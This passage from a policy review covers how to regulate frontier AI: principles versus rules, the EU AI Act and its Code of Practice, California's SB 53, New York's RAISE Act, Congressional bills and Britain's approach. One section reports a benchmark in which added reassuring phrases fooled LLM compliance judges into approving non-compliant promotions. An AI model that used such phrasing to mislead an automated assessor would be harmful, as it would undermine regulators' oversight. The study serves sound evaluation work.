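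Hadfield thinks hiring is only part of the problem, because most of the relevant knowledge is inside companies and protected by trade secrecy. She and two colleagues proposed a national registry in 2023. Developers would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run, and what they knew about a model's capabilities and risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check that a model was registered. The registry's staff would build expertise before anyone had to decide on detailed safety rules.

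### AI as a compliance judge

Regulators short of staff might hope to have AI models do some of the judging. In August 2026 Dipankar Sarkar tested this in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, using 168 invented promotions for cryptoassets. The models had to decide whether each promotion complied with one of two British financial principles. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the other is the Consumer Duty's requirement to deliver good outcomes.

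On ordinary examples, the best judge was right 96% of the time about fairness and 74% of the time about good outcomes. Sarkar then tested it on non-compliant promotions with reassuring phrases added, such as "Client can absorb a total loss". Its accuracy fell to 27% on good outcomes but only to 92% on fairness. A second model from a different developer often disagreed with it about the doctored Consumer Duty examples.

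The test had only 28 doctored examples, Sarkar alone set the correct answers, and the main judge was an open-weight model well behind the best available. But the weakness it revealed matters for safety cases, because companies also write those to persuade an assessor. A regulator could use a model to find passages worth questioning, but should not let the model approve a safety case until the regulator has tested whether companies can fool the model in this way.

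### No date for the rules

Schuett and colleagues name better practices and more capable regulators as the two conditions for moving from principles to rules. They give no test for either condition and no timetable, and they do not say who would decide when to move.

The condition about capacity is also ambiguous. A regulator with better experts can write better rules, but it can also judge companies more reliably under principles, so it needs rules less.

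Experience can lead regulators away from rules, as it did with nuclear power in the United States. Regulators there began with specific requirements for power plants, to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptably low. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission started moving towards principles in the 1990s, as it became clear that the requirements were too burdensome and had still failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island in 1979.

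Schuett and colleagues warn that the nuclear comparison is imperfect, since early regulators knew more than the industry did. That helps explain why nuclear regulation could start with rules, but not why regulators moved away from them after decades of experience. The case therefore still counts against expecting requirements to become more specific as knowledge grows.

The best defence of leaving the date open is that nobody can predict when a rule will be safe to write. Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives the example of thresholds based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU set one at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and the Biden administration one at 10<sup>26</sup>, at a time when companies improved models mainly by training them on more data with more computation. Companies then found they could also improve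 results by letting models reason for longer before answering, and training thresholds do not count the computation this uses. Caputo accepts that rules need some specificity to mean anything, but warns that too much can become a trap.

Company policies change quickly too. Anthropic replaced its February 2026 framework three times by the end of May. Some of the changes may have been minor, but a regulator that had copied the February text into a rule would soon have been enforcing an outdated version.

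A legislature could leave the date open but, for example, require the regulator to go through the paper's eight questions for each requirement every year and publish its reasons for keeping any requirement abstract. Without a duty like this, the principles could easily last longer than they should, because companies like flexibility and supervisors like discretion.

### Capture and arbitrary decisions

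Advocates of supervision acknowledge its dangers. Wills warns that officials may make arbitrary or biased decisions, block useful innovations, or become too deferential to companies that can pay much higher salaries. Bennett thinks most problems with supervision apply to regulation in general, but that supervision makes regulatory capture worse. Officials may go easy on a company because they hope to work there, or because they have come to see things its way after years of constant contact with its staff.

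Ball also worries about capture by other industries. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies have reasons to fear competition from AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to lobby. They might, for instance, press for a rule requiring licensed professionals to review any AI output that competes with their work. Ball thinks legislatures should settle such conflicts openly.

A narrow mandate would help with Ball's worry, because a regulator that could act only on severe safety risks would have no authority to protect lawyers from competition. Written reasons and a right of appeal would help a company that got worse treatment than its rivals.

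Neither would do much about a supervisor who is too friendly to the company, because the company would have no reason to appeal. Outsiders have to be able to notice the problem. This makes the independent evaluators in Schuett and colleagues' proposal more important than they first appear, provided they can publish at least some of their findings and do not depend on the company for their next contract. Ford's conditions for financial regulators apply here too, including independence from industry and a willingness to disbelieve what companies say.

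### Private regulators

Ball proposes instead that private bodies oversee developers. The government would authorise several of these bodies, which would compete on matters such as cost and technical standards, and developers could choose whether to take part. A developer that met a body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when customers misused its models.

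Ball gives three practical reasons for doubting that a government agency could keep up:

- Overseeing AI will probably require using AI aggressively, and agencies tend to be slow to adopt new technology.
- Congress may not pay for the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips, was short of money and using outdated computer systems despite bipartisan support for its mission.
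- Companies may not share sensitive information with an agency that could use it against them.

Hadfield also wants competing private regulators, but in her version the government sets the outcomes they have to achieve. For example, it might decide that a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than it already is with other tools. Licensed private regulators would turn that into technical requirements, and each developer would choose its regulator. Because the private regulators would write detailed rules to implement the government's principle, this approach could bring rules in sooner than Schuett and colleagues expect.

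Under private governance, developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Ball includes safeguards against this, and Hadfield would have the government license the regulators and keep checking their results. But to tell a strict private regulator from a lax one, officials would still need much of the expertise that private governance was supposed to make unnecessary. ARI adds that a market of independent private assessors does not exist yet. ARI would have the government do the work first and hand some of it over later.

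New Zealand tried something similar with buildings. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with performance requirements and let owners hire private certifiers, instead of the local council, to check the work. Many houses built over the next decade leaked and rotted. Untreated timber and fashionable but vulnerable designs contributed to the failure alongside the flexible code. The political scientist Peter May studied the failure in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (2003), which Schuett and colleagues cite, and stressed the need for accountability when a law leaves the methods open. Parliament tightened the system in 2004. Owners could eventually see the damp and the country could repair the damage, but frontier AI regulators may not get a similar chance to recover from a failure.

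### Rules for stopping a release

ARI wants firmer regulation than the staged approach, though it does not criticise Schuett and colleagues by name. It calls for mandatory standards that the government ultimately sets, substantive testing before release, and a "rules-based approach to controlling AI deployment". It also wants the government to have a fair and clearly defined procedure to restrict, pause or prohibit deployment if a developer violates clear standards or its model poses substantial risks to public safety.

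Recent events make this attractive. ARI reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Officials were already exercising the kind of discretion that critics of supervision fear, but no statute defined when they could use it or how a company could object.

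ARI's proposal is closer to the staged approach than it sounds, because its reason for acting, "substantial risks to public safety", is a broad principle, and somebody would have to judge whether a particular model posed such risks. The procedure can still be specific about who decides, how quickly, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. Lawmakers can write such a procedure before they know which safeguards work best, so the uncertainty that Schuett and colleagues emphasise is no reason to delay it.

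The main disagreement is about who sets the safety standard in the meantime. Schuett and colleagues would let companies write their own frameworks and have regulators challenge those frameworks. ARI would not let developers set standards alone, even at first, but it accepts that much of the expertise is inside the companies and should inform the rules. A government that followed ARI's advice would therefore still have to learn from the companies it regulated.

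## How frontier AI laws and bills divide principles from rules

No government has adopted the staged approach as Schuett and colleagues describe it. The European Union comes closest, with a broad duty in its AI Act, a more detailed code beneath it and an office that can question developers. California and New York impose precise duties to publish and report, but leave most safety decisions to the companies. Three proposals in the US Congress would go further. Britain still has no law on developing frontier AI.

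### One duty in the EU

The AI Act became law in August 2024. Its heaviest duties on general-purpose AI apply to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including risks that arise during development. The article doesn't list the risks or set an acceptable level for them, so it is close to a pure principle.

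The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and finished in July 2025. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer has to:

1. write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models;
2. identify the model's systemic risks, always including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
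3. analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe it would be;
4. decide whether the risk is acceptable by comparing the model with measurable tiers that the developer has defined itself;
5. add safeguards, and hold the model back if the risk is still unacceptable;
6. send the AI Office a report with its results and reasoning.

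The Code is therefore quite specific about the procedure, but the developer chooses the tiers. This is roughly how Schuett and colleagues wanted the law to treat safety frameworks. The report in the last step also resembles a safety case, although the developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before releasing the model.

Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From principles to rules* with four others, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code. His role doesn't show that the paper shaped the Code, because the Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks already contained most of the same steps.

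The Code's incident reporting requirements are much more rule-like than the Act's. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code gives them two days to send a first report if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### The word "appropriate"

Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* counted the word "appropriate" 107 times in the safety and security section of the Code's third draft, published in March 2025. For example, developers had to reassess systemic risks at "appropriate milestones" during training, which they would define beforehand, perhaps as every two- to fourfold increase in effective computing power.

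The magazine found most of the requests sensible on their own but complained that nobody knew what evidence should make a developer stop. Suppose a developer runs 100 copies of a model to see whether they can plan a nuclear fusor and order the parts. It is unclear whether the developer should pause training if six succeed, or if 60 do. Quick multiple-choice tests can't settle this, and the more revealing tests take much more time and computing power, which developers would rather use for research.

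Inference Magazine concluded that the draft gave the AI Office almost complete power to decide what was appropriate. A future official might be far stricter than the drafters intended, as the magazine thinks happened with radiation limits in nuclear power. It also pointed out that the same wording allowed lenient enforcement if the United States pressured the EU.

Both dangers are real and familiar problems with principles. But a more precise text would not have helped much with the fusor test, because the drafters had no better basis than anyone else for choosing six copies or 60. It would help more if the AI Office published its reasons whenever it accepted or rejected a developer's risk tiers. Those decisions could then work like the precedents in Kaplow's analysis and gradually settle what "appropriate" means.

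### The Code's legal force

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every developer of a model with systemic risk. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the article, although following the Code is not conclusive proof. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance by other adequate means.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Refusing does little to remove the uncertainty, because Meta must still satisfy Article 55 and now has no agreed text to cite as evidence that it complies.

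The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them followed a year later. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that would mainly postpone the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and would leave the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks unchanged.

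The EU can make that duty more specific in two ways. The AI Office can help revise the Code, or European standard-setting bodies can write a technical standard. Following that standard would bring a presumption of compliance, which is stronger protection than the Code offers. The Act has no test for when the standard should replace the Code, and the staged proposal similarly lacks a trigger.

### California's two bills

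California first tried to regulate frontier AI with SB 1047, a bill whose final version covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing power to train. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill had two main parts. The first would have required developers to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The second would have given developers a duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sought damages if they failed and harm followed.

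"Reasonable care" is an ordinary legal principle that courts already apply to most people who injure others through carelessness. Critics complained that it was too vague for a field with so few established safety practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the bill may only have codified existing duties and made them more concrete. If so, its defeat left developers with the same vague duty and less guidance about what it meant.

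A better objection is that a court would have decided what care was reasonable mostly after a disaster. Officials could have read safety plans earlier, but this would not have amounted to continuing supervision. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he objected instead that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which contains no general duty of reasonable care. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover matters such as capability thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but the company chooses the thresholds and safeguards. New York's RAISE Act is similar:

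| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow it; the company decides what is safe enough | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
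| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The deadlines, the topics and the duty to publish are rules. But neither law requires a developer to keep its risks at an acceptable level, which is the principle that Schuett and colleagues wanted at the centre of the regime. A company that wrote a weak framework and followed it would comply. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to no longer included the ban.

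*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence. Acting too early could entrench bad policies, but acting too late could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 therefore relies on developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. The report treats the law as a first step and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

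SB 53 is weaker on checking compliance. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing it, so officials have to rely largely on incident reports, whistleblowers and what companies send them. California also hasn't settled how detailed the frameworks must be, which *Trust but Verify* lists among the choices that will shape the law for years. If officials accept a few general paragraphs about thresholds, the public will learn little from the frameworks. One *Trust but Verify* writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

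Starting in 2027, a California agency will recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who is covered. There is no similar procedure for making the safety duties stricter, so doing that would probably take another statute. New York's new office can issue regulations, which gives the state a quicker way to add detail.

The federal government has threatened state laws like these. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft federal bill that Congress has not enacted, included a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the block could override three state laws on frontier developers.

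### Models or companies

A statute has to define whom it covers, even when its duties are abstract. The laws in Europe and California do this partly with a threshold for the number of operations used in training, which is one of their most rule-like parts. Caputo warned that this kind of number could become a trap.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They also show that the operations are hard to count. It is unclear whether a developer should include the computing power it used to generate artificial training data, or a training run that failed and had to restart. If a covered model is used to find a much more efficient design, it is also unclear whether the law covers the cheaper models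 built with that design.

Each state could answer these questions differently, and a developer could choose a counting method that keeps its model just below the threshold. Regulators would then have to audit the count, which would take time without making any model safer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. Its requirements could then reach the company's activities as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and watches for insiders who might sabotage critical systems. They take no position on how strict those requirements should be. (Ball has since joined OpenAI.)

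This suits the staged approach's continuous oversight. The obvious gap is that a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply. SB 53 already combines the two methods, because its heavier duties apply only to developers that have both trained a large enough model and earned more than $500 million in a year. Spending would be a better measure than revenue, since a well-funded laboratory could build a frontier model before it had anything to sell.

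### Three proposals in Congress

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds "signs of an emerging consensus" elsewhere in government on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. Members of Congress now disagree mainly about what the government should add to these frameworks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

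The FRONTIER Act is the closest to California's approach. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the July 2026 version. Its main duties, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, submit to independent audits, and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, without the formal support of her original Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. The new version has no binding federal safety standards.

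Independent auditors would therefore supply much of the judgment. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for this kind of system. He argues in another statement on Capitol Releases that freezing "perfect rules" in place won't work, and that accountable, competing verifiers will. Freedman may be right that verifiers can adapt faster than Congress, but if they check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will approve a company with a weak framework as readily as one with a good framework.

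Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also rely on independent verifiers, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Officials can grant licences under a principle or a rule, so requiring a licence doesn't determine how specific the safety standard should be. It does put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Schuett and colleagues left open who should bear it.

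Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. This would address Bennett's worry about a regulator that sees a model only at launch. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

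The draft would also let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to specify and adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in ...", and require meaningful human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These are powers to write rules later, since the draft leaves the limit on capability growth to be set once it is clearer what the limit should be.

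In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Celeste Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, promises companies "clear rules", while Sara Jacobs stresses that the bill can adapt as the technology changes. The bill can do both if the regulator updates its standards often, but then much of the law's content will depend on the regulator's expertise.

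Unlike Schuett and colleagues' proposal, the draft sets a timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, while most other measures would start after 18 months. The regulator could use that time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Hashim and colleagues think 18 months is far too long at the current pace of AI progress. The wait is particularly hard to justify for incident reporting, which California has required since January 2026. The White House is also acting without waiting for Congress, and its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

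In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate to empower the government, not AI companies, to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and for states to be free to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet the first request. The SAFE AI Act would, although a binding standard could still be either a principle or a rule.

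### Britain's missing law

Britain has tried another kind of regulation by principle. In 2022 the government asked existing regulators to follow shared principles when dealing with AI in their own fields. They were to concentrate on serious risks, coordinate with one another, and prefer guidance or voluntary measures to new burdens. The principles put no new legal duty on the companies building frontier models.

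*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts how ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the UK's existing approach look insufficient. In response, the government set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks and hosted the first AI Safety Summit, but it did not regulate frontier development. Labour promised to do so when it took office in 2024, but had not a year later.

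Ritchie and colleagues recommend "a flexible, principles-based regulator" to oversee the most advanced AI development. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues proposed, but it is hardly independent support, because Anderljung co-wrote both papers and both came out of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

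Britain has therefore taken the steps of the staged approach in an unusual order, building up expert staff in its institute (now the AI Security Institute) before giving developers any legal duties for those experts to check. The institute has tested many frontier models by agreement with the companies, but it has no statutory power to test a model if the company refuses.
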